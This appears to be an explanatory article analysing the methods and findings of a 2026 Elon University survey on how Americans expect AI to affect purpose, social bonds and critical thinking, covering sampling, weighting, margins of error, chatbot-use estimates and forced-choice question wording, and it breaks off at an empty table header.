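# The 2026 Elon University survey on AI, human purpose and social bonds

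## What the survey was and how it was done

*Human Purpose in Peril* (2026), by Lee Rainie and Janna Anderson, reports a national survey on what Americans expect artificial intelligence (AI) to do to human purpose, social bonds and independent thinking. The Imagining the Digital Future Center, a research group at Elon University in North Carolina, surveyed 1,505 U.S. adults between 14 and 18 May 2026, of whom 1,163 used large language models, and published the results on 14 September. A large language model (LLM) is an AI system, trained on text, that answers in ordinary language. Most people use one through a chatbot, a product they can talk with, such as ChatGPT, Gemini or Claude. Rainie and Anderson often shorten "chatbot" to "bot".

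The public's expectations were mostly gloomy. Of all adults, 69% said AI will weaken bonds between people, and 64% chose a statement that AI will undermine purpose and meaning over a hopeful alternative. Asked whether other people will keep the ability to think critically, 55% were not confident and 15% were. Yet 65% had used an LLM in the past week, and users who saw an effect on themselves mostly called it a good one. Among users, 52% said AI had improved their motivation to learn new skills and 5% said it had worsened it. The results were similar for creativity (45% to 8%) and critical thinking (42% to 8%). However, 51% of users felt at least some of the time that they were being lazy or taking shortcuts when they used chatbots, and 39% said they were growing too dependent on them for answers. Among institutions that might help people adapt, technology companies ranked first, with 39%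 of adults expecting them to be extremely or very effective.

### The center and its authors

The Imagining the Digital Future Center says it dates from 2000 and took its present name in 2024, when it widened its research agenda. Under its old name, Imagining the Internet, it mainly collected predictions about digital life from technologists and scholars. According to the center's *Research Methodology, Topline Findings and Acknowledgements*, it did many of those studies with the Pew Research Center, a large U.S. polling organisation. Rainie came to Elon from Pew. According to Clifford Lynch, who contributed to one of the center's expert reports, Rainie joined Anderson, a long-standing collaborator, after retiring from Pew's Internet and American Life project.

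Anderson and Rainie (2026) call the center a non-partisan initiative that works for the public good in *Building a Human Resilience Infrastructure for the AI Age*. That report, a canvass of experts, was released in April, and Rainie describes the May survey as a follow-up to it. The experts' concerns therefore probably influenced the choice of topics, though the questionnaire also gave users plenty of opportunity to report benefits.

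### From 1,505 people to U.S. adults

A poll like this usually begins with a panel, a standing pool of people who have agreed to take surveys. To build a probability panel, the polling firm picks homes at random from lists of addresses or telephone numbers and invites the people who live there, and nobody can join without an invitation. The firm then draws a new random sample of members for each survey.

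Most people invited to join a survey panel either never join or don't answer a given survey. AP-NORC (2026), a polling partnership of the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, interviewed 1,117 adults from such a panel on the same five days in May. Its household recruitment rate was 24.9% and 26.4% of the invited members completed the survey, so the cumulative response rate was 6.6%. Pew Research Center's *The American Trends Panel survey methodology* (2026) reports that 87% of the sampled panelists answered a February survey, but the cumulative rate was only 3% after counting everyone who had declined to join the panel or had left it. Low response rates bias the results only if the people who don't answer differ from those who do. That could happen in a survey about AI, because panelists answer mostly online and people who avoid web surveys may well avoid chatbots too.

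Other firms let panelists sign themselves up instead of recruiting them at random. Elon used one such firm, YouGov, that same month for *The Rise of AI Companions* (Rainie and Husser, 2026), a study of people who turn to AI for emotional or social purposes. YouGov interviewed 4,268 internet users between 18 and 22 May, then kept 4,031 who matched a census-based sample on gender, age, race and education. Of these, 1,000 qualified as people who use AI in this way. The survey's claim to represent the country rests on the matching and on the weights applied afterwards.

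SSRS probably did the fieldwork for *Human Purpose in Peril*. It runs a probability panel, which it surveys twice a month for several clients at once, and Elon had used that panel for both of its 2025 surveys. The dates also fit, but this is weak evidence because AP-NORC's dates were identical. The questions are better evidence. SSRS's *AI User Metrics Report* (2026) covers past-week use of ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Meta AI, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek, split into personal and business purposes, among about 1,000 adults interviewed on 14-18 May. Rainie and Anderson give past-week figures for the same seven products, with the same split. A shared set of interviews would explain the overlap, but the firm's identity remains uncertain because YouGov was involved in the companion survey.

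Elon's 1,505 interviews include an oversample, meaning the pollsters deliberately interviewed more members of some group than its share of the population would produce. Pew, for example, oversamples non-Hispanic Asian adults because there would otherwise be too few for precise estimates. If SSRS did supply the interviews, Elon's total could be a standard wave of about 1,000 adults plus about 500 more.

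An oversample distorts the raw totals, and weighting removes the distortion. Suppose a group makes up 10% of adults but 20% of the sample, so that 301 of the 1,505 respondents belong to it. Each of them gets a weight of 0.10/0.20 = 0.5 and counts as half a person. Each of the other 1,204 gets a weight of 0.90/0.80 = 1.125. The weighted sample then has the right proportions. To estimate the percentage of all adults who would give a particular answer, pollsters divide the total weight of the respondents who gave it by the total weight of all respondents. Pollsters weight by several traits at once. For its 2026 survey on AI, the Annenberg Public Policy Center weighted by age, sex, race and ethnicity, education and region. For Rainie and Husser's survey, YouGov also weighted by home ownership and 2024 presidential vote.

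Weighting can't correct for a trait the pollsters didn't measure. If people who like new gadgets are more likely to join a panel than others of the same age, education and region, the weighted sample will still have too many of them.

The survey produced a topline, a published list of each question's exact wording and the weighted percentage of respondents who gave each answer. Press releases, charts and summaries include only parts of it.

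### How precise the percentages are

Even a perfectly run survey would give slightly different numbers if the firm drew its sample again. The margin of error describes that variation: it is the range around a percentage within which sampling chance would usually keep it, by convention in 95 samples out of 100. The formula is

margin = 1.96 × √(deff × p(1 − p) / n)

where n is the number of people who answered, p is the share giving the answer (0.64 for 64%), and 1.96 is the number of standard errors that takes in 95% of a normal distribution. Pollsters usually quote the margin at p = 0.5, where p(1 − p) reaches its maximum.

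The remaining term, deff, is the design effect, the factor by which weighting and sample design increase the variance of an estimate. A simple random sample has a deff of 1. Unequal weights raise it, because a few heavily weighted people can then have a large effect on the result. A common approximation is n × Σw² / (Σw)², where w is each person's weight. In the invented example above, the average weight is 1 and the average squared weight is 0.2 × 0.25 + 0.8 × 1.266, or about 1.06, so the oversample alone increases the variance by only about 6%. Weighting on many traits at once increases it more.

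With a design effect (deff) of 1, the minimum margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.25/1,505), or about 2.5 points, for all adults and about 2.9 points for the 1,163 users. With an assumed deff of 1.4, the margins rise to 3.0 and 3.4 points, the same as for simple random samples of 1,075 adults and 831 users.

Comparable surveys suggest that a design effect of 1.4 is a fair assumption. The Annenberg Public Policy Center reports a design effect of 1.67 and a margin of 3.48 points for its 1,320 respondents, and the formula reproduces that margin to within a hundredth of a point. Working backwards from published margins gives a design effect of about 1.7 for AP-NORC's May survey and about 1.4 for both Pew's survey and Rainie and Husser's. *Methodology and topline findings* (Imagining the Digital Future Center, 2025) gives a margin of 3.5 points for Elon's July 2025 survey of 1,005 adults on the SSRS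 panel, which implies a design effect of about 1.3. With design effects from 1.3 to 1.7, the margin for the May 2026 survey would run from 2.9 to 3.3 points for all adults and from 3.3 to 3.7 for users. However, published margins do not always include the design effect. For Elon's January 2025 survey of 939 people, the Imagining the Digital Future Center (2025) reported a margin of 3.2 points, which is what the formula gives with a design effect of 1.

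None of this undermines the main results. With a design effect of 1.4, the 64% on purpose has a margin of error of 2.9 points, so the true figure is likely between 61% and 67%, allowing for sampling error alone. Comparisons over time are less certain because both surveys have sampling error. The share of users who think AI models are smarter than they themselves are rose from 49% in early 2025 to 56%. The earlier survey had only 500 users, and with a design effect of 1.4 for both surveys, the margin of error on the change is about 6 points, only slightly less than the 7-point rise.

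The margin of error covers only chance in sampling, not the effect of a question's wording. Rainie and Husser warn alongside their figures that surveys are subject to several kinds of error that nobody can measure.

### Two populations in one report

The footer on every page of *Human Purpose in Peril* attributes the data to a "survey of U.S. adult LLM users", which is wrong for the headline findings. The main text attributes the figures on bonds and purpose to U.S. adults. Reporting that 65% of the sample had used an LLM in the past week, up from 52%, would also make no sense if everyone in the sample were a user. The footer may be left over from the January 2025 survey, in which almost all the questions went only to users. The Imagining the Digital Future Center warned readers then to attribute the answers to "LLM users" and not to all adults.

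The findings divide as follows.

| Who answered | What the figures cover |
|---|---|
| All adults (1,505) | AI and human bonds (69% expect weakening); purpose and meaning (64% expect harm); confidence in other people's thinking, use of AI and motivation; past-week use of LLMs and of each chatbot; AI's influence on daily routine; which institutions will help |
| LLM users (1,163) | Feeling lazy (51%), over-dependent (39%), like a cheat (39%) or manipulated (22%); tasks and life decisions; building one's own AI agent (20%); whether AI is smarter; traits improved or worsened; emotions about AI; checking of answers |
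| Users of one particular chatbot (number varies) | Whether they use it for personal or business purposes |

Some of the groups in the last row are small. For example, 9% of adults had used Claude in the past week, which is roughly 135 people in a sample of 1,505. Percentages for that group have a margin of error of 8 points before adjusting for the design effect and about 10 after.

The 1,163 LLM users make up 77% of the people interviewed, but after weighting, only 65% of adults had used an LLM in the past week. Either the 1,163 include people who use LLMs less than weekly, or the oversample added extra users, whose share the weighting then reduced, or both.

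The division also limits what readers can conclude from comparing the two halves of the report. The figures on worry cover all respondents, including people who never use chatbots, while the figures on satisfaction cover only people who chose to use one. The headline percentages don't separate out users' answers to the questions about society, so readers can't tell from them whether satisfied users are also worried.

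### Where the summary outruns the data

The web page for the Imagining the Digital Future Center's *Human Purpose in Peril* (2026) opens with the claim that nearly two-thirds of adults think AI is "likely to seriously diminish humans' sense of purpose, agency and thinking". The data support part of that claim. The figure for the purpose question was 64%, but the question offered only two statements, with no degrees, so it didn't measure whether respondents thought the effect would be serious. The question about bonds did offer degrees, and 33% chose the strongest answer, "a lot".

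The two-thirds figure has less support for agency and thinking. The results under that heading come from three questions about confidence in other people: 55% were not confident that people will retain the ability to think critically and evaluate information, 50% that most people will use AI appropriately and effectively, and 46% that people will maintain their motivation and purpose. None of these is near two-thirds. Respondents could also truthfully answer "not confident" without predicting a bad outcome, either because they had no idea how things would turn out or because they never thought much of other people's reasoning. On each question 15% were confident, and between 30% and 39% took neither side. A summary closer to the data would be that 64% expect AI to undermine purpose, and that about half lack confidence in how other people will cope.

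On its home page, the center drops the word "seriously" and says only that AI is likely to "undermine" the three things. It still applies the two-thirds figure to all three.

The web page and the press release from Elon University (2026) also mistakenly attribute the good experiences to "daily" users. Rainie and Anderson's figures are for all LLM users, and people who use a chatbot every day probably like it better than people who use one occasionally. The report also overstates the good news in one place, where it says users "overwhelmingly" reported improvement in themselves. That is fair as a ratio of improved to worsened, but motivation to learn was the only one of the eight traits that more than half of users said had improved. For social skills, 18% reported improvement and 9% reported worsening, so nearly three-quarters reported neither.

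Two smaller discrepancies concern single numbers, and no major finding depends on either. The first is the share of users for whom an LLM played a role in a career change, which is 34% in the full report and 31% on the web page. Both describe the same interviews, so one of the figures must be wrong. The topline is the better source for this figure. The second is the 73% of users who said chatbots have better ideas than they do at least a small amount of the time. The listed parts are 8%, 31% and 30%, which add up to 69%, and rounding could explain only a point or two of the difference. The summary may have left out a stronger answer, such as "almost always", that a few percent chose, or one of the numbers may be a misprint.

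Some of this blurring also appeared in press coverage. Sanchez (2026), in *Survey*, a news item in the trade publication Inside Higher Ed, gave most of the main figures correctly two days after the release. But it treated the user group as the 65% who had used an LLM in the past week, and reported that 56% of "respondents" think AI models are smarter than they are and that 88% learn something new from AI at least some of the time. Both figures are shares of users. Before weighting, 56% of 1,163 users is about 43% of everyone interviewed. For two of the three confidence questions, the article also changed "not confident" to "worried", which is a stronger claim. Its opening line said Americans were "increasingly concerned" about connection, agency, purpose and thinking. The comparisons with early 2025 that Rainie and Anderson highlight are for LLM use and whether AI is smarter than its users.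 They give no earlier figures for worries about purpose and bonds, so their data cannot show whether those worries are growing.

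## How many Americans use chatbots, and what counts as use

Rainie and Anderson report that 65% of adults had used an LLM in the past week. Of all adults, 43% had used ChatGPT, 38% Google's Gemini, 19% Microsoft's Copilot, 13% Meta AI, 9% Claude, 7% Grok, 3% DeepSeek and 7% some other bot. Two bots were used by 22% of adults and three or more by 19%, which leaves 24% who used only one. Among adults who don't work, 49% were weekly users.

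SSRS's tracking survey, which probably shares interviews with Elon's, produced the same total, 65%, and its figure for each product was within two points of Elon's. The survey sampled 1,030 adults, according to PPC Land's *65% of Americans now use AI weekly* (2026), an article in the marketing trade press. Use fell with age, from 78% of adults under 35 to 51% of those 55 and over.

A weekly user may use a chatbot very little. The polling firm Ipsos (2026), working with the research group Epoch AI (2026), interviewed 2,021 adults in early March. Of those who had used an AI service in the past week, 34% had used one on only one day and 16% on nearly every day. Even on their busiest day, 62% had used it for only one or two quick tasks. Chatbots may also handle only a small share of searches, even if most adults use them in a given week. PPC Land cites a Datos analysis in which AI tools accounted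 for 1.65% of U.S. desktop search events in early 2026.

### What "built an agent" could mean

In the Elon survey, 20% of LLM users said they had built their own custom AI agent, as did 36% of users aged 18-29. Developers usually use "agent" to mean a system that carries out a multi-step task by itself, such as comparing hotels and booking a room. Building one from scratch takes some skill, but ChatGPT, Gemini and Copilot also let people make a customised version of the chatbot in minutes, without programming, by typing standing instructions and perhaps uploading a few files. Microsoft calls the result an agent, and a respondent who had made one could fairly have answered yes. Some people may also have counted a chatbot to which they had given a name and a personality.

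Many of the 20% probably had something simple in mind. When Ipsos asked past-week users in March how they had ever interacted with AI, only 9% chose a system that completed tasks autonomously, with "autonomous AI agent" as the example. People who build such a system normally use it too, so the share of builders should be smaller than the share of users. Agents may have spread between March and May, but a loose reading of "agent" seems more likely than a doubling in ten weeks, especially among builders.

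### From "ever" to "past week"

Rainie and Anderson describe the 65% as "up from 52% in early 2025". The 52% matches the figure in *Close encounters of the AI kind* (Rainie, 2025), which reported Elon's first survey of LLM users. SSRS screened 939 members of its panel between 21 and 23 January 2025 and gave the full questionnaire to the 500 who qualified as users. All but two of them answered online. The margin of error for the 500 was 5.1 points. Some questions went to only 261 or 239 of them, with margins of 7.0 and 7.5 points.

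The screening question was whether people "ever use" LLMs "such as" ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude, Copilot or an open source model. The answers, as percentages of all adults, were:

| Answer in January 2025 | Share of adults |
|---|---|
| Almost constantly | 5% |
| Several times a day | 7% |
| About once a day | 5% |
| Several times a week | 10% |
| Less often | 25% |
| Not at all | 47% |

Only the 27% of adults in the first four rows are certain to have used an LLM in a typical week. The 25% who answered "less often" could include someone who used ChatGPT every Sunday and someone who had opened it twice since it came out. Past-week use in January 2025 was therefore between 27% and 52%, so the rise to 65% was between 13 and 38 points. A person who uses a chatbot every other week has about an even chance of having used it in any given week. If that were typical of the "less often" group, past-week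 use would have been about 40% and the rise about 25 points.

Comparing "ever" use in January 2025 with "past week" use in May 2026 understates the growth. Everyone who used an LLM in the past week has also used one at some point, so the "ever" figure for May 2026 must be at least 65%. The same applies to adults who don't work, 41% of whom had ever used LLMs in January 2025 and 49% of whom were weekly users in May 2026.

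A second mismatch has the opposite effect. The January 2025 question asked about LLMs in general, with a few examples, while the 2026 results cover named products individually. Someone who has used Gemini only inside another Google service might say no to the general question and yes to "Gemini". Rainie said in 2025 that the true share of users was probably above 52% because people might not know that an everyday app contained an LLM.

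In January 2025, 72% of users used ChatGPT, 50% Gemini and 39% Copilot, or 37%, 26% and 20% of all adults. In May 2026, 43% of adults had used ChatGPT in the past week, 38% Gemini and 19% Copilot. These figures suggest that Gemini grew the most of the three, gaining 12 points to ChatGPT's 6 despite the stricter time limit.

According to the web page for Rainie and Anderson's report, the growth peaked sharply among adults aged 18-29, among other groups. But 77% of that age group already used LLMs in January 2025, compared with 42% of people aged 50-64 and 28% of those 65 and over. Older people had much more room for growth, so the groups listed on the web page may be those with the highest use rather than the fastest growth.

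Other surveys also show use rising, though from lower levels. The financial data company S&P Global (2025) found that 24% of adult internet users in the U.S. were using a generative AI tool in early 2024, 33% that autumn and 46% in late 2025.

SSRS's tracker offers a closer comparison because it measures past-week use throughout. It coincidentally also started at 52%, in February 2026, and reached 65% three months later. Edison Research (2026), the part of SSRS that runs the tracker, called this "monumental growth". With samples of 991 and 1,030 and a design effect of 1.4, the margin of error on the change is about 5 points, so chance alone is unlikely to explain it. But SSRS added Meta AI to its list of products on 10 March, so anyone who used only Meta AI would have counted as a non-user in February and as a user in May.

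That probably accounts for a small part of the rise. In Elon's May figures, the shares for the individual products add up to 139 points, including 13 for Meta AI. If Meta AI made up the same proportion of the 24% of adults who used a single product, about 2% of adults used only Meta AI. Without them, the rise would be about 11 points.

### Why Pew found 49%

In February 2026, Pew Research Center asked 5,119 adults whether they ever use an AI chatbot "like ChatGPT, Gemini or Copilot", and 49% said yes (*American Trends Panel Wave 187*, 2026). That is 16 points below Elon's figure from three months later. Sampling error could account for at most 3 or 4 points of the difference.

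| Survey | Date | What people reported | Share of adults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rainie | January 2025 | Ever using LLMs | 52% |
| SSRS's *Half of Americans using AI chat on weekly basis* (2026) | 5-9 February 2026 | Using an AI platform in the past week | 52% |
| Pew Research Center | 17-23 February 2026 | Ever using an AI chatbot | 49% |
| Ipsos | Early March 2026 | Using a listed AI service in the past week | 50% |
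| Rainie and Anderson | 14-18 May 2026 | Using an LLM in the past week | 65% |

The difference in survey dates looks like the biggest reason for the 16-point gap. SSRS found 52% in the same month as Pew's survey and 65% in May, so 13 of the 16 points appeared after Pew had finished interviewing. This explanation relies heavily on one tracker, but Ipsos's 50% in March supports the 52% starting figure.

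The date can't explain all of the difference, because Pew's question should have produced a higher number than SSRS's in February. Pew counted everyone who ever uses a chatbot, which includes people who hadn't used one that week. Pew also asked users how often they use chatbots, on the same scale as Elon's 2025 survey, and found that 34% of adults use one at least several times a week and 15% less often. Pew's results therefore put past-week use in February between 34% and 49%, while SSRS found 52%.

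The most likely cause is that a named product, unlike a "chatbot", may be built into another product. Ipsos asked people who had used Gemini in the past week how they had reached it, and let them choose more than one answer. Of these, 47% had seen an AI-generated summary at the top of ordinary Google results, and 39% had gone to Gemini's site or app and typed a question. Among Meta AI users, 55% had used a feature inside WhatsApp, Instagram, Facebook or Messenger, and 21% had gone to Meta AI itself. Copilot users most often encountered it inside another Microsoft product, such as Word or Excel (61%).

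Many people use AI in these ways without thinking of themselves as chatbot users. In Pew Research Center's survey, 60% of adults said they ever read AI summaries at the top of search results, but only 49% said they use chatbots. So at least 11% of adults read the summaries and say they don't use a chatbot. If a pollster asks about Gemini by name, some of them may say they use it.

A comparison of ChatGPT with Gemini supports this. People mostly use ChatGPT by opening it, whereas Google has built Gemini into its search engine. In February, Pew found that 44% of adults ever used ChatGPT, and SSRS found that 36% had used it in the past week. If the same ratio held for Gemini, Pew's 24% who ever use it would imply a past-week figure of about 20%. SSRS found 26%, which is higher than Pew's figure for people who *ever* use it.

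Naming products one by one may also help people remember using them. Pew did this too, asking all respondents about ChatGPT, including those who had just said they don't use chatbots. But it asked half the sample about three other products and the other half about a different three. Because no respondent was asked about all seven, Pew's topline can't show how many adults would have said yes to at least one.

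There is less evidence that differences between the samples explain the different results. Ipsos and SSRS use separate panels, both recruited at random. When Ipsos asked about a list of products, its figure for past-week use was within two points of SSRS's. Pew's and Elon's estimates of ChatGPT use were also close in early 2025, when 34% of adults told Pew they had ever used it and Elon's figures implied 37%.

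The surveys' estimates are closer for regular use. In the Ipsos survey, 65% of past-week users, or about 33% of all adults, had used AI on at least two days. In Pew's, 34% of adults used chatbots at least several times a week. The estimates differ mostly because of occasional users, whose answers depend on whether glancing at a search summary counts as use.

Some of the growth between February and May could come from people learning that the summaries they were already reading came from Gemini. Reported use of Gemini rose from about a quarter of adults to 38%, by far the largest gain of any product, but that figure doesn't distinguish these people from new users.

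### Who the 1,163 users were

In January 2025, Elon defined a user as anyone who had ever used an LLM. Judging by the sample sizes, its May 2026 survey seems to have counted only people who had used one in the past week.

The calculation assumes that Elon's 1,505 interviews are SSRS's 1,030 plus 475 more, and that all 475 were with LLM users, added to make the results about users more precise. Subtracting these from the 1,163 users leaves 688 among the original 1,030, or 67%. That is close to the weighted 65% who had used an LLM in the past week. Elon had also sought out users before, for its entire 2025 sample.

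The old definition also fits the numbers. If the extra interviews had nothing to do with AI use, the 1,163 would be the 77% of respondents who *ever* use LLMs, 12 points more than the weekly figure. That gap is believable, given that 15% of adults told Pew they use chatbots less than several times a week. The past-week definition seems only somewhat more likely.

The definition of use affects every comparison between users in 2025 and users in 2026. Of the 52% counted as users in 2025, 25 points were people who used LLMs "less often", so light users made up nearly half the group. A past-week test would remove many of them. This could affect, for example, the share of users who think AI is smarter than they are, which rose from 49% to 56%. If, to use invented figures, 41% of light users and 56% of regular users thought so in both years, the 2025 result would be 0.48 × 41% + 0.52 × 56%, or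 about 49%. Removing the light users would raise it to 56% without anyone changing their mind.

Having fewer light users in the group could also raise the figures for particular experiences, good and bad, because people who use chatbots more have had more chances to have them. This may explain some of the increase in the share of users whom an LLM had helped with a medical condition, from 37% in 2025 to 49% in 2026. The share who felt they were becoming too dependent on LLMs rose from 33% to 39%, but the earlier figure comes from one of the half-samples, so the margin of error on the change is about 7 points even if the definition of use stayed the same.

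## What the question about purpose measured

The 64% figure on purpose comes from a forced choice, a question that makes respondents pick one of two statements. In the first, AI will undermine "our sense of purpose and meaning in life" by "replacing human beings in most tasks". In the second, AI will allow people to find "greater purpose and meaning" by "freeing human beings from most routine tasks". Rainie and Anderson report that 64% of all adults chose the first statement and 36% the second. The two shares add up to 100%, so either almost everyone picked a statement or the percentages leave out the people who didn't.

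Elon University's press release, *Elon survey finds most Americans believe human purpose is in peril* (2026), overstates the result, because a person can prefer one statement to another without believing either.

### Two predictions in each statement

Each statement combines a prediction about what AI will do with a prediction about how people will feel as a result. To agree fully with the pessimistic statement, a respondent has to expect that AI will replace people in most tasks and that this will weaken people's sense of purpose, the feeling of having aims worth pursuing.

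People can therefore disagree about the statements for different reasons. Imagine two teachers who both think work gives life much of its purpose. One expects AI to replace most teachers, while the other expects it to take over only the marking. They would probably choose different statements, although they disagree only about the technology. Now imagine two accountants who both expect AI to take over most tasks. One dreads the empty days, while the other looks forward to them. They too would choose different statements, but because they disagree about what makes life meaningful. The 64-36 result doesn't show which kind of disagreement is more common.

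The statements also aren't opposites, so a person can accept both or reject both. Three more invented respondents show what happens then:

- A plumber expects AI to handle some paperwork and leave nearly everything else to people. Neither statement describes the future he expects. He might choose the hopeful one because its forecast about AI is milder, or the gloomy one because he thinks losing work *would* be bad for people.
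- A nurse expects AI to take over most tasks. She thinks people who lived for their jobs will feel useless, while others will flourish with more time for their families. She agrees with both statements and has to decide which group matters more.
- A student has never thought about the subject. He picks whichever statement sounds more like something he has heard.

The survey counts all three together with people who wholeheartedly believe the statement they chose.

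The two statements also differ in strength. Replacing people in "most tasks" is a bigger change than taking over "most routine tasks". And "will undermine" is a firmer prediction than "will allow us to find", since AI could give people an opportunity that few take. Read literally, the gloomy statement is harder to accept, which makes the 64% it received more impressive. But many respondents probably didn't read it that closely, and it is hard to guess how much loaded words like "replacing" and "freeing" affected their answers.

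Neither statement has a date, so one respondent may have pictured 2030 and another 2100. "Our" is also vague, but it seems to mean people in general, so someone could choose the gloomy statement without expecting to lose their own sense of purpose.

### Why pollsters use forced choice

One good reason to offer two statements is what survey researchers call acquiescence, the tendency of many people to agree with any single statement a pollster gives them. *The Effect of the Question on Survey Responses* (Kalton and Schuman, 1982) describes a test of it by Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser. Some respondents had to agree or disagree that individuals are more to blame than social conditions for crime and lawlessness. Others got the statement that social conditions are more to blame. If wording had no effect, the share agreeing with the first statement would equal the share disagreeing with the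 second. Instead, 59.6% agreed with the first and 43.2% disagreed with the second.

Question form also affected answers in the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey. In 1974 it gave some respondents an agree-disagree item about women in politics and others a balanced forced choice on the same subject. The effect generally appeared again in 1982, according to *Replication of Two GSS Question Form Effect Experiments* (1988). If Elon had only asked people whether they agreed that AI will undermine purpose, the tendency to agree with statements could have raised the total. Respondents can't simply agree when they have to choose between opposing statements.

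However, writing out an opposing statement can change what a question is about. Kalton and Schuman report that adding a token alternative, as in "favour or oppose", usually makes little difference, but adding a full counterargument often makes a large one, in some cases because it introduces a new issue. Elon's hopeful statement introduces relief from routine tasks, which a simple denial of the gloomy statement would not mention. The prospect of fewer routine tasks may have attracted some of the 36%.

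The order of the statements probably matters less. Kalton and Schuman found that people tend to slightly favour the first option in a written list, and experiments with questions read aloud found an effect of around 2%. Even if every respondent saw the gloomy statement first, subtracting an effect of that size would still leave it with a clear majority.

### What happens when people can choose the middle

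The main weakness of forced choice is that it records undecided people as having taken a side. Researchers have measured this with split-ballot experiments, in which randomly assigned groups answer different versions of a question. Presser and Schuman, for example, asked whether marijuana laws should become stricter or less strict, and offered only some respondents the option of keeping them the same. Kalton and Schuman report that in Presser and Schuman's series of experiments, offering a middle answer raised the share of neutral replies by 10 to 20 percentage points. In a second series, by Kalton, Julie Roberts and Tim Holt, the increase was 15 to 49 points.

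Few people volunteer a middle answer if the pollster doesn't mention one. Suzer-Gurtekin (2024), in *Effect of branching middle responses in dichotomous scales on web surveys*, summarises earlier telephone research in which 11% to 49% of respondents chose a middle answer when it was offered but did not volunteer one. The fact that Elon's respondents picked a side is therefore weak evidence that they didn't hold a middle view.

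The effect of a middle option on the 64% would have depended on how many people chose it and which side they came from. In the simplest case, the same proportion, m, of each side would have chosen it, and the share choosing the gloomy statement would have fallen to 64% × (1 − m). That share would have been 58% if a tenth of respondents had chosen the middle option, 51% if a fifth had, and less than half if more than 22% had.

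When a question about AI offers a middle answer, more than 22% of respondents may well choose it. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) compares several national surveys. In one that Pew conducted in June 2026, respondents could say they were more concerned than excited about AI, more excited than concerned, or in between, and 37% chose the middle answer. If the same share had chosen a middle answer in Elon's survey, the formula would put the gloomy statement at 40%.

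The formula may be wrong, though, because people don't always leave the two sides in proportion. Presser and Schuman found that the balance between supporters and opponents stayed the same, but it changed in two of the three comparable experiments by Kalton, Roberts and Holt.

### What a middle answer means

Someone who picks the middle answer may have a moderate opinion, lean one way but not want to think hard about it, or have no opinion. *Middle Alternatives Revisited* (Sturgis, Roberts and Smith, 2014) examined how common the last of these is, using a 2008 British survey of 3,113 people with questions about the European Commission, nanotechnology and genetically modified food. Interviewers asked everyone who answered "neither/nor" what they meant. Only 16%, 13% and 25% on the three questions said they had an opinion right in the middle. After also classifying explanations that people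 gave in their own words, the researchers found that between three-quarters and nine-tenths of the middle answers meant "no opinion".

Sturgis and colleagues deliberately picked topics that few people think about, and they expect the share to be lower on more familiar ones. AI is familiar by now, but most people may not have considered its effect on the meaning of life.

People with no opinion will often give one anyway. Schuman and Presser asked about two proposed laws that hardly anyone could have heard of, and 30% of respondents took a position. When the question included a "no opinion" option, 10% or fewer did. In their other experiments, removing the people without opinions usually made little difference to the balance among everyone else. Pew Research Center's *How adding a ‘Don’t know’ response option can affect cross-national survey results* describes a similar pattern in online surveys,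 where a "don't know" option can noticeably change individual percentages but wouldn't greatly change conclusions about how countries compare.

Researchers disagree about whether a middle option makes answers better or worse. Some think it lets people avoid picking a side when they could do so with a little effort. Sturgis and colleagues also cite work by Duane Alwin, who found that questions with three answers were less reliable than questions with two. But in *Middle Alternatives, Acquiescence, and the Quality of Questionnaire Data*, O'Muircheartaigh, Krosnick and Helic analysed a 1992 European experiment on attitudes to science and technology and found that a middle option reduced random error without making the answers less valid.

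The most relevant evidence for Elon's question comes from Wang and Krosnick's study of six telephone surveys. Some of the questions presented two conditions, and forcing people to pick one by leaving out the middle answer, "about equally," made the data worse. In the invented example, "about equally" would have suited the nurse, "don't know" would have suited the student, and "neither" would have suited the plumber.

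### The same worry in a question about confidence

Rainie and Anderson also asked how confident people were that others will maintain their sense of motivation and purpose as AI advances. This question addressed nearly the same worry, but it did allow a middle answer. Of all adults, 46% were not confident and 15% were confident, which leaves about 39% in between.

The same people answered both questions in the same interviews, so neither the date nor the choice of respondents can explain why 64% of adults gave the pessimistic answer to one and 46% to the other. At least 18%, the difference between the two figures, chose the gloomy statement but did not say they lacked confidence that people will keep their motivation and purpose. At least 21% chose the hopeful statement but did not say they were confident of this, and they make up more than half of the 36% who chose that statement.

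The questions differ in wording as well as format. The confidence question doesn't mention tasks, so respondents didn't have to accept a forecast about AI replacing workers. It also mentions motivation alongside purpose. People can say they are "not confident" without predicting harm, so it is surprising that fewer respondents gave the pessimistic answer to this question.

### The July 2025 survey of twelve human capacities

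Ten months earlier, the Imagining the Digital Future Center had asked 1,005 adults about purpose in a third way. Respondents had to imagine the year 2035 and judge how life with advanced AI would have changed twelve human capacities and behaviours. For each one they could choose more negative change than positive, more positive than negative, a fairly equal mix, little or no change, or "I don't know". The results were:

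| Capacity or behaviour | More negative | More positive | Equal mix | Little or none | Don't know |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social and emotional intelligence | 55% | 9% | 19% | 6% | 10% |
| Thinking deeply about complex concepts | 53% | 14% | 16% | 5% | 12% |
| Metacognition (thinking about thinking) | 53% | 10% | 19% | 5% | 13% |
| Individual agency | 49% | 11% | 23% | 6% | 12% |
| Empathy and moral judgment | 49% | 8% | 20% | 10% | 13% |
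| Decision-making and problem-solving | 48% | 16% | 22% | 4% | 10% |
| Innovative thinking and creativity | 45% | 17% | 23% | 4% | 11% |
| Confidence in one's own native abilities | 43% | 17% | 22% | 6% | 12% |
| Mental well-being | 42% | 12% | 23% | 8% | 14% |
| Self-identity, meaning and purpose in life | 42% | 9% | 25% | 10% | 13% |
| Trust in shared values and norms | 41% | 9% | 26% | 10% | 15% |
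| Curiosity and capacity to learn | 38% | 24% | 23% | 5% | 11% |

On identity, meaning and purpose, 42% of respondents expected mostly negative change and 9% expected mostly positive change. Another 48% chose one of the other three answers. Of the items on the list, only curiosity and trust in shared values had smaller shares of negative answers.

Elon University's *Poll*, the press release for the survey, quotes Rainie as saying the population fears that AI could diminish many of the qualities "that make us uniquely human". Negative answers outnumbered positive ones on all twelve items, which supports this, but they were a majority on only three, and purpose wasn't one of them. According to the same release, the public was also more likely than the experts Elon had consulted to answer "don't know".

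The survey also asked more broadly how LLMs will change "the essence of being human" by 2035. The most common answer, at 41%, was a fairly equal mix of better and worse. Another 25% said mostly for the worse, 9% said mostly for the better, 20% didn't know and 5% expected little or no change. Few respondents expected AI to have little effect overall. In a separate question, 52% expected the overall change in human capacities and behaviours to be considerable or dramatic, and another 38% expected it to be moderate.

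### Whether pessimists are a majority

| Elon's question | Date | Pessimistic | Neither side | Optimistic | Pessimists per optimist |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
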